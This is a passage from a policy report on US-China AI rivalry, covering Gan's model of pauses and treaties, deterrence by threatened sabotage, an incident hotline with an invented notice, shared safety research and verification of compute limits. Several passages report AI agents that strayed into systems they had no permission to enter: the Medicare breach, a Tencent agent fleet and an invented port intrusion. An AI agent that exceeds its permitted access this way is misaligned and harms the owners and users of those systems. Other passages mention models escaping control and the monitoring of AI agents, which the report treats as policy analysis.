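With these inputs, the leader can stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. If the leader spends that year on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If it uses the computing power to serve customers instead, the chance is still 71%, and the follower overtakes it. This supports Amodei's view that a slowdown does little good unless researchers use the time well.

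The 29% also depends on Gan's assumption, used in the main results, that neither country's AI is dangerous once one country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. If the follower instead continues development to the end, the chance of a catastrophe after the leader's pause is 94%. A careful leader would then have made its own laboratories much safer, but not the follower's.

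### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Some domestic safety rules increase the overall risk of catastrophe in this model. A risk ceiling, for example, makes the leader slow down just enough to keep each month's chance of a catastrophe below a limit. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance of a catastrophe in either country rises from 80% to 97%. If the leader instead has to use older models for its research, its own risk falls to 68%, but the overall risk rises to 87%.

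Both rules cause most of their delay near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the distance in about three months. If it slows down there, the follower has time to catch up and run equally powerful systems, but the follower's safety research progresses only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The follower's contribution to the world's risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule on older models.

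A rule that spreads the delay evenly does much better. In the best version Gan tried, the leader puts 5% of its computing power into making models more capable and 25% into safety throughout.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of a catastrophe if danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if the follower's development continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
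| Stops for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Stops for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |

This is awkward for Amodei, because his waiting period resembles the rule on older models. He would also block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, which is somewhat like the risk ceiling. Gan doesn't test these proposals, and the effect of a waiting period would depend on its length. But the results are a reason to combine such rules with measures that slow the follower, and Amodei wants to pair his domestic rules with chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

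In the model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3. The two cuts differ in kind, and Gan doesn't consider what either would cost. Still, the results suggest that American laboratories could delay a follower as much by guarding their methods as Washington does by restricting chips.

### What an agreement adds

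An agreement adds little in the first year. If both countries stop for 12 months and continue their safety research, the chance of a catastrophe is 27%, compared with 29% when the leader stops alone. The advantage comes later. The leader can't stop alone for a second year without being overtaken, but two countries that keep an agreement can. The chance falls to 7% after a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3% after 36. (If the follower's development continues after the leader finishes, even the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance.)

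But an agreement also becomes harder to keep. Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so a secret programme would need only 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

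Gan then asks when both governments would still choose to cooperate. On his invented scale, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, which is no better than complying.

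As the time for catching a cheat shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of catching one at 32%. Neither country will accept monitoring that costs it more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With the monitoring cost Gan chose, the required monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

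| Terms or circumstances | Last month in which cooperation still pays |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring. The 31.8-month figure is close to the end of the example's 36-month pause. After that, the pause would expire before a cheating country could catch up.

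Gan warns that these dates aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in the inputs move them a lot. The governments in his game expect milder risks than the rest of the model implies, and when he uses the model's own risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even at month 18, cheating would succeed about two times in three. Each country will also race if it expects the other to, so an agreement might not hold even when the model allows cooperation.

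The AI Futures Project's own plan calls for a five-year pause, much longer than any period in the table. Its supporters would need much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop computing power from growing.

The lead and the agreement also support each other in this model. A follower with less computing power needs longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond, so chip controls could help an agreement last. But a lead can make the follower less willing to sign. If the leader expects to end up with 55% of the control over AI after an open race, instead of half, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.8.

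On this evidence, a technological lead can replace an agreement for roughly as long as the follower needs to catch up, which would take a year on Gan's assumptions and could easily take less. This works only if American law makes every domestic developer use that time for safety and the leader can find some way to deal with the follower's accidents afterwards.

### How would China respond to a large lead?

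Arguments for a technological lead usually assume that China would keep developing AI but not otherwise react to the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and how a slightly better model would turn into military power.

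China might refuse to negotiate. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI is similar, a large lead would give Washington more leverage but make a deal less likely. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* argues more mildly, in response to Amodei's essay, that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

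China might also attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned. They treat this as a reason not to race, but others hope the same danger could keep the peace.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other if each could destroy the other in return. In Hatz's summary of the AI version, if each country can attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, neither may dare to seek dominance through superintelligence.

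Suppose the United States begins an AI project that could give it permanent military superiority. China threatens to stop it, perhaps by corrupting the training run through a cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. If the United States believes the threat, it has no reason to spend money on a project that China will wreck. China holds back from a similar project because the United States could make the same threat. Neither country has to trust the other, sign an agreement or admit inspectors.

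A threat against a rival government's data centres would replace the part of an agreement that forbids a sudden bid for dominance. Hatz notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy also includes making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, whom such a threat wouldn't stop.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage has to meet some of the same conditions as an arms control treaty. It has trouble with all three of the separate tasks listed in an American assessment, cited by Gan, of a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

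Detection is difficult because the most important progress may be invisible. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and an improved algorithm leaves nothing to photograph. Supporters can reply that detection needn't be perfect. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, and 22% would be enough if sabotage left the cheat with nothing. The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it is to keep a huge programme secret. But Gan's numbers apply to countries already keeping an agreement. Without one, a government that holds back can't be confident that its rival is doing the same.

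Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. Nuclear weapons have few peaceful uses, but a data centre that trains chatbots could also train a system meant to defeat an enemy. Amodei thinks AI is already beginning to improve itself across the industry, so there may be no clear point at which an ordinary project becomes intolerable. A rival might attack too early and start a conflict over a commercial product, or wait until the system could defend itself. A supporter of the threat could say that vague limits encourage caution because nobody knows how far it is safe to go. But vague limits work better if both governments have at least discussed them, and such discussions would already bring them closer to an agreement.

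The risk of escalation may be the most serious objection. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers. Supporters could point to milder sabotage, such as a cyberattack that might ruin months of training without hurting anyone, but this may not achieve much because developers can keep copies of their work and start again. The more damage a threatened attack would do, the less likely the other side is to believe that its rival would risk a war to carry it out.

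A country can also use threats to protect its data centres. One paper that Hatz reviews suggests that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure. If the threat of retaliation works, it makes the threat of sabotage ineffective.

Accidental attacks would make deterrence through threats of sabotage more dangerous. If an American company's AI agents accidentally damaged a Chinese data centre while both countries were openly preparing to sabotage each other, Beijing would have good reason to think the attack was deliberate. Governments that relied on such threats would therefore need the incident channel even more than they do now.

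The threat of sabotage also wouldn't make laboratories more careful. A company that trains an ordinary model carelessly isn't seeking dominance, so its rival has no reason to attack, even though the model could still escape control. Fear of sabotage might even lead developers to hide their work from outside evaluators.

Deterrence by sabotage might be better than nothing if talks had failed and one government were about to attempt a crash programme. It could last only while both countries' projects remained visible and easy to damage. Security against theft also makes a laboratory harder to sabotage, so each country would weaken its rival's threat by protecting its own models. A government that thought its project was safe from attack could then go ahead with a crash programme, and its rival would have to decide quickly whether to strike anyway.

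## What can rivals share or check without giving away secrets?

Any agreement on AI requires each government to reveal something to its rival, and the security risk depends on what it reveals. A warning about an accident gives away a few facts about one event, but an inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how a country builds its best models. American and Chinese officials could exchange warnings and a good deal of safety research at little risk. Verifying limits on AI development would expose much more, and engineers haven't finished the tools that could reduce how much.

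### What an incident channel has to settle

Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* for a direct line more than two years before the governments agreed to set one up. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which recommends how to design the line, explains that existing lines fall short in speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. For example, a general who answers a military telephone may not know what a runaway AI agent is or whom to ask about it.

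The time companies have to report accidents to their own government adds to the delay in warning a rival government. If a company has three days to tell its government, and the government has one more day to tell its rival, the warning may come four days after the discovery. That is far too slow if AI agents are still attacking a hospital, so urgent cases need a phone number that a company's security staff can call at night.

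Companies will also be tempted to keep quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October a security team with Californian roots reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but found no deliberate targeting, and it traced the activity to tests of other companies' models. It isn't obvious whether either government should have sent a notice about the incident.

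The governments therefore need a threshold for notifying each other. Paul Triolo, the technology policy adviser, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce a notice every week, and officials might stop reading them. Chan's would probably leave out a case like the Medicare breach, which did little direct damage, even though Beijing might have suspected espionage if the same agent had opened files in a Chinese ministry.

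Two reporting thresholds would work better than one. Governments could send an immediate notice when an AI system harms people or enters a power grid, a hospital, a bank or a government network in the other country. They could list less serious cases once a month.

They also have to decide which kinds of events to report on the line. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The line suits accidents much better, since a government using AI to hack its rival won't report it. Theft is harder to classify. If a criminal gang steals an American model's weights, Chinese banks need to know. But if American officials suspect Chinese spies, a notice would be an accusation, so they will probably send it another way or not at all.

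A channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new ones. CAISI and China's CNCERT would be natural choices, because both already employ people who understand how AI systems fail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has a particular problem, because many senior officials leave when the president does.

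### A specimen notice

In this invented example, agents in an American company's training run break into the computers of a port operator in eastern China. Washington's first notice might contain the following.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Time and urgency | 14 March 2027, 06:20 UTC. Urgent. First notice. |
| What happened | AI agents in a test at a US company entered a port operator's computers in Zhejiang province between 02:10 and 05:35 UTC today. |
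| Known harm | The agents changed crane schedules. We know of no injuries. |
| Present state | The company shut down the agents at 05:35 UTC. We have seen no activity since. |
| Intent | No US government body ordered this activity or knew of it before 05:50 UTC. |
| What you can check | The traffic came from the 14 network addresses attached. It should stop at 05:35 UTC. |
| What we ask | Block these addresses, keep your records and tell us if the activity continues. |
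| What we don't know | Why the agents chose this target, and whether they left any software behind. |
| Next contact | The duty officer will write again by 08:20 UTC, in English and Chinese. |

The notice omits the model's name, the flaw that let the agents in and the method the company used to detect them. The port operator will want details of the flaw so it can repair it. But American ports may have the same flaw, and sharing those details could show Chinese hackers how to break into them. Washington could first tell the operator which service to switch off, then send the details once American ports have repaired the flaw.

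Beijing learns from even this short message that an American laboratory has agents that can enter a port's systems, and that the company took more than three hours to stop them. That seems a small sacrifice to avoid a military response to an accident.

A hostile government could also attack the port deliberately and send the same notice to make it look like an accident. Chinese engineers can use the list of addresses to confirm that the traffic stopped when Washington said it did, which shows that the sender is well informed and that the danger has probably passed. But a deliberate attacker could stop on time too, so Beijing would need later evidence, such as the instructions the company gave its agents, to show that the break-in was an accident.

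The receiving government should also have to make promises about how it will use the notices. If it publishes every notice, or uses one to justify new sanctions, the other side will stop sending them. Triolo thinks that a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The nuclear precedent is encouraging, though it took a crisis to create. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two governments signed the Hotline Agreement in 1963, nine months after the crisis, setting up a line for written messages. Operators tested the line every hour.

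One early use of the Washington–Moscow hotline closely resembles an AI incident notice. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think they were attacking Egypt.

The United States and China have a hotline between their leaders and a Defense Telephone Link, but Chinese officials haven't always taken American calls. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, saying that the United States hadn't created the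 right atmosphere.

A minister who answers a phone call has to say something, and may not want to before the leadership has settled its position. A written notice only needs to be acknowledged. The AI channel should therefore carry text, and the technicians on duty should have standing permission to acknowledge messages without asking anyone. Regular tests would show both sides that the line works. Beijing might still not reply, but its engineers would have the list of addresses to block.

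The line also needs regular meetings to support it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Those conditions don't guarantee that talks will continue. Beijing called off the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI line should have its own staff and rules, so that it stays open if one government cancels the talks.

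Some incidents will look like military attacks, whoever caused them, so the people running the AI line should be able to pass a notice to military commanders within minutes. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on communication between their armed forces.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

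Joint research gives each side more opportunity to learn from the other than an incident notice does. Bucknall and colleagues ask three main questions about any proposed project. Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities, either everywhere or mainly in the rival country? Could it expose sensitive information? And could it give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door in shared software?

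Sharing safety research is awkward because it often makes AI more useful. Developers use human feedback to teach models to behave well, and the same training makes the models better at following instructions. A testing technique can also help a competitor. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

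Bucknall and colleagues apply their criteria to four areas of work. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Advancing capabilities | Exposing information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm what the owner has already claimed | Work on hardware may reveal chip designs or security systems | A partner may hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
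| Shared protocols | Very unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Little, if they avoid security details | A country may bend a standard to suit its companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Software and computing power for safety research can also build stronger models | Some, where it connects to national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can improve a rival's model | High for cyberattacks or weapons, low for bias and false statements | Joint tests may require privileged access to models |

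Bucknall and colleagues favour verification research and protocols as areas for cooperation. Verification research can be limited to confirming claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, without helping anyone train a better model. A protocol, meaning an agreed procedure or standard, mostly records what both sides already know. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder but don't recommend avoiding them.

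These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the favourable verdict on verification covers research into methods more than their use. Two universities can design a device for counting chips together without exposing anything important, but letting a rival's inspectors carry it into a working data centre could expose secrets.

The criteria suggest several projects that the two governments could start soon. They could agree on a definition of an AI incident, which the channel needs anyway. They could write a standard for protecting model weights without revealing how any company meets it. They could compare ways of testing the software that monitors AI agents, which is less risky than comparing tests of the agents' own abilities. Scott Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which would be fairly safe if officials described when they test a model, who sees the results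 and what they do after a failure. They should leave out the questions they use to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a list of those questions is partly a guide to doing so.

*MAD problem*, an article on the US-China AI talks, describes a fear among some people in China that even sharing safety data is a ruse to take Chinese technological secrets. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to propose many of the subjects. Joint drafting might help, because Chinese officials would find it easier to trust a protocol they had helped write.

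American and Chinese researchers cooperate on AI far more than their governments do. They collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most common foreign partner on AI safety. Most of this work is published, so it reveals no secrets to either country. That is a good reason not to restrict it when officials tighten the rules on more sensitive research.

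### What happened when rivals shared nuclear safety technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied a similar question by comparing American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and with China, including attempts that failed. According to Hatz's summary, what the United States could share depended most on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other.

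Early permissive action links, simple locks on warheads, were easy to share without giving away secrets. More complex safety devices were much harder to share because engineers had to work together closely to fit them to a particular weapon, and each side risked revealing how its weapons worked.

AI safety methods differ in the same way. One government can explain to another, in a sentence, the idea of keeping a separate system that can cut an agent's internet access. A tool that looks for signs of deception inside a particular model is more like a later nuclear device, because engineers may need the model's weights to fit the tool to it. By Ding's reasoning, the United States and China should exchange general methods now and leave help with particular models until they trust each other more.

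The comparison with nuclear weapons probably makes sharing AI safety techniques look easier than it is. A lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger, but a technique that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes it better at hacking. The nuclear cases are also few. Still, they are evidence that rivals can share important things, since the United States chose to help the country whose missiles were aimed at it.

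### Checking a limit

The hardest case is an agreement that forbids something both sides want to do. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would first declare its data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors would then check those declarations against what they could see.

Chips are the best thing to count, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and frontier training needs thousands of them. Inspectors could use the factories' records to follow each batch to a data centre, then visit to count the chips and check what they were being used for. Each country would also use its own satellites and spies to look for sites the other hadn't declared.

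In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turn this approach into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Under their draft, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run the inspections.

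The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 4 × 10²⁴, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ figure in China's proposed export rule. Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

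An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need five years to reach the banned level. The limit on unmonitored chips is therefore effective against a small group with one hidden rack.

With a state, even a small gap in the count could matter. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ calculations in three days. Inspectors would need an extremely accurate count, or other methods to find what it missed.

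### Checking research

Limits on chips also become less effective over time, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on more capable AI as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce such restrictions.

Scher cites earlier research which found that about half the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that capacity without monitoring, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all the clusters of that size.

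But many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so a serious project eventually needs more computing power and becomes easier to detect. Also, perhaps only tens of thousands of people in the world can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut the effort put into such research to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most effective ways to detect secret projects. An agreement could offer informants money and give their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, with no right of refusal,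 but no member has ever requested one. The threat of inspection may be enough to deter violations, or governments may find a request too provocative.

Known laboratories are easier to watch. Inspectors could work there permanently, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978, or software could scan a laboratory's code and report only whether it contains forbidden research. One of Scher's better ideas is to examine all large training runs for methods that nobody has published or declared. Someone who invented a better algorithm in a hidden laboratory would then have trouble using it in a large, monitored data centre.

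Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, and it will get worse. A hidden project currently needs both chips and experts, and the experts may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project will need only chips. Governments that want checks therefore have a strong reason to agree on them soon.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A demands even more, because it calls for a five-year pause. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of a pause, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Inspectors would have to count new chips as fast as factories made them, or governments would have to limit production. A hidden share of the world's computing power that was harmless in the first year could be dangerous by the fifth.

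Governments could start using informants, interviews and intelligence quickly, but Scher thinks the methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, expects that after a deadly AI accident, an American president will go to Xi and demand that China stop. "Today we do not have the verification technology" to confirm that China had stopped, he said in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. If an agreement comes about this way, officials would have weeks to set up a verification system that takes engineers years to build.

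### When proof gives too much away

Even if the technology existed, a country might refuse to let its rival use it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps the other side defeat that country. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, so both countries keep arming even though each would prefer a deal.

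Gan's thresholds for an agreement are a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time and a monitoring cost below 1.5 units. Suppose satellites have almost no monitoring cost but catch only 15% of cheats, while unrestricted inspections catch 70% but expose secrets worth 2 units. Neither can support an agreement, because satellites catch too few cheats and inspections expose too much. A method that caught 40% of cheats and exposed secrets worth 1 unit could support one, because it would meet both thresholds.

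It is hard to check a rival's AI work without exposing its secrets. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos without revealing how to build a missile. But the most valuable secrets in an AI laboratory are often small ideas about training, which an inspector who reads the code can remember. A list of data centres is sensitive too, because a rival's armed forces could use it to choose targets, and it would be especially useful to a country that relied on the threat of sabotage.

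Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit that verification may leak sensitive information but accept the risk because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller won't be persuaded. It is more useful to compare methods by how much they reveal for the assurance they provide.

| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | Main weakness |
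|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres and heavy electricity use | Nothing that the owner hands over | Can't show what the chips are computing |
| Chip counts | Whether declared computing power matches production records | Where data centres are and how big they are | Hidden or smuggled chips |
| Informants and interviews | Whether a secret project exists | Whatever the person knows | People may be too frightened to talk |
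| Resident inspectors | Whether a known laboratory follows the rules | Working methods and security arrangements | They see only the sites they live at |
| Automated code review | Whether a project uses forbidden methods | Very little, if it reports only a yes or no | Someone may rig or fool the software |
| Monitoring devices on chips | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Depends on the design | Tampering, and the technology isn't ready |

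Automated review eases the problem most, at least in theory, because no foreigner has to read the code. But each side has to trust the reviewing software, and a country might plant a flaw in it that hides its own violations or copies its rival's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. That should make planting a back door much riskier, though intelligence agencies are good at finding flaws and keeping them secret.

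The Open Skies Treaty is another useful model. Its members agreed in advance how sharp the cameras could be, and the country under observation could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. An AI agreement could treat measuring equipment the same way. Chinese engineers could take apart an American power meter before it entered a Chinese data centre, or build one to a joint design. Both sides would then know which numbers it sent out.

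Rivals can use intelligence work to check on each other without being given access, but each side has to tolerate the other's monitoring. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let the parties verify compliance with their own satellites and sensors and forbade them to interfere with each other's. An AI treaty could similarly forbid countries to disguise their data centres, but monitoring would be less effective than it is for missiles because AI projects leave fewer traces.

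Informants are probably more likely to expose American violations than Chinese ones. An American engineer who discovers a secret project can go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who does something similar risks a long prison sentence. Some American critics of arms control also expect Beijing to cheat while American courts make American companies comply. These differences are a reason for Washington to insist on chip counts and inspections that don't depend on a free press. They are a weaker reason to reject any agreement, because without one Chinese laboratories would face no limit.

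The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the opposite view. It supports continuous talks, a hotline and voluntary norms, but says negotiators must avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", because one country might hold itself back while the other didn't. That risk is a good reason to avoid limits that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to avoid verification, which is meant to show whether the other country is holding back too.

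### Could export-control tracking do the job?

The US government is already building part of a chip-counting system for another purpose. The customer checks and monthly reports in the November rule, and the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act, could give treaty inspectors a good first list of American chips abroad.

The list would leave out much of what they need. Export officials want to know whether a chip is in the wrong country or serving the wrong customer, but a chip can sit where its licence allows and still train a forbidden model. The system also doesn't cover American companies' data centres at home, which Beijing would want to check first, and it can't track chips that China makes itself. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times. The more it succeeds, the less of its computing power American tracking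 will cover.

Beijing also has good reason to refuse. It would be letting its main rival put a tracking device inside its most important computers, and a device that reports a chip's location might also be able to report other things or switch the chip off. In July 2025, while Congress was considering compulsory tracking, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing may have been looking for an excuse to promote Chinese chips, but a government in its position would worry about back doors anyway.

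Honest declarations could get Chinese companies into trouble too. Some of them probably have chips that reached China illegally. If Beijing listed those chips for a treaty, American prosecutors could use the list to find the smugglers, and the Commerce Department could use it to close the route. That would give China a reason to hide the chips, which would make the count unreliable. Under an agreement, both sides would need to promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls, much as the Australian inquiry wanted to protect companies that report their own incidents.

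According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Beijing would also regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. A tracking system that began as a way to keep China behind would reinforce that scepticism.

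Better terms might change some minds in Beijing. The two countries could design the tracker together, put it in American data centres as well as Chinese ones, and send the readings to a joint office instead of the Commerce Department. Washington could also offer China an incentive, such as licences for better chips on condition that they carry the tracker. China would gain computing power, and the United States would know how much China had. But Washington would have to let its rival buy some of the chips it has withheld for four years, and it couldn't take them back if the agreement collapsed.

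## What can other countries and international bodies do?

The United States and China might let a third party hold chip readings that they wouldn't give each other. Other countries also need protection that a bilateral channel can't provide. Even if the incident channel had been open last summer, it would have carried warnings only between Washington and Beijing, but the agents that reached Medicare's files had broken into an Australian system.

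Other governments and international bodies can publish evidence, test models and make rules for their own markets, but none has yet been able to bind either power. The two powers' positions on global governance contain some safety policy, but they are also meant to win customers and allies.

### What China proposes

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. The Chinese plan covers computing infrastructure, open-source models, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, systems for testing AI, shared information about threats and a way to respond to emergencies.

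China wants the United Nations to play the main role in international AI governance. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). He also called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework the day before.

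*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, makes a fuller case for a UN-centred system. They argue that one country's rules can't easily constrain a technology that crosses borders, while no country can escape the consequences, and they complain that export controls leave less room for cooperation. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as Western academics. The report shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on a long text about safety, but not that their governments would accept the duties in it.

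China has also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organisation in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organisation is based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The news site Arab48 (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy has joined, but the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

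So far, the World AI Cooperation Organization offers little on safety. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no duty to test a model or report an accident. China's bid for influence is more obvious. It also runs a group at the UN that helps other countries build AI expertise, and in two years it brought nearly 200 representatives to workshops in China, according to ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). Poorer countries need trained people to judge AI systems for themselves, but officials who learn on Chinese systems will probably be more inclined to buy them and to back Chinese technical standards.

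China also uses these forums to attack American chip controls. In November its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should avoid overextending the concept of national security or putting up technological barriers, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. The same criticism applies to China, whose own concept of national security includes culture and the economy, and which had proposed licences for exporting its largest models a month earlier.

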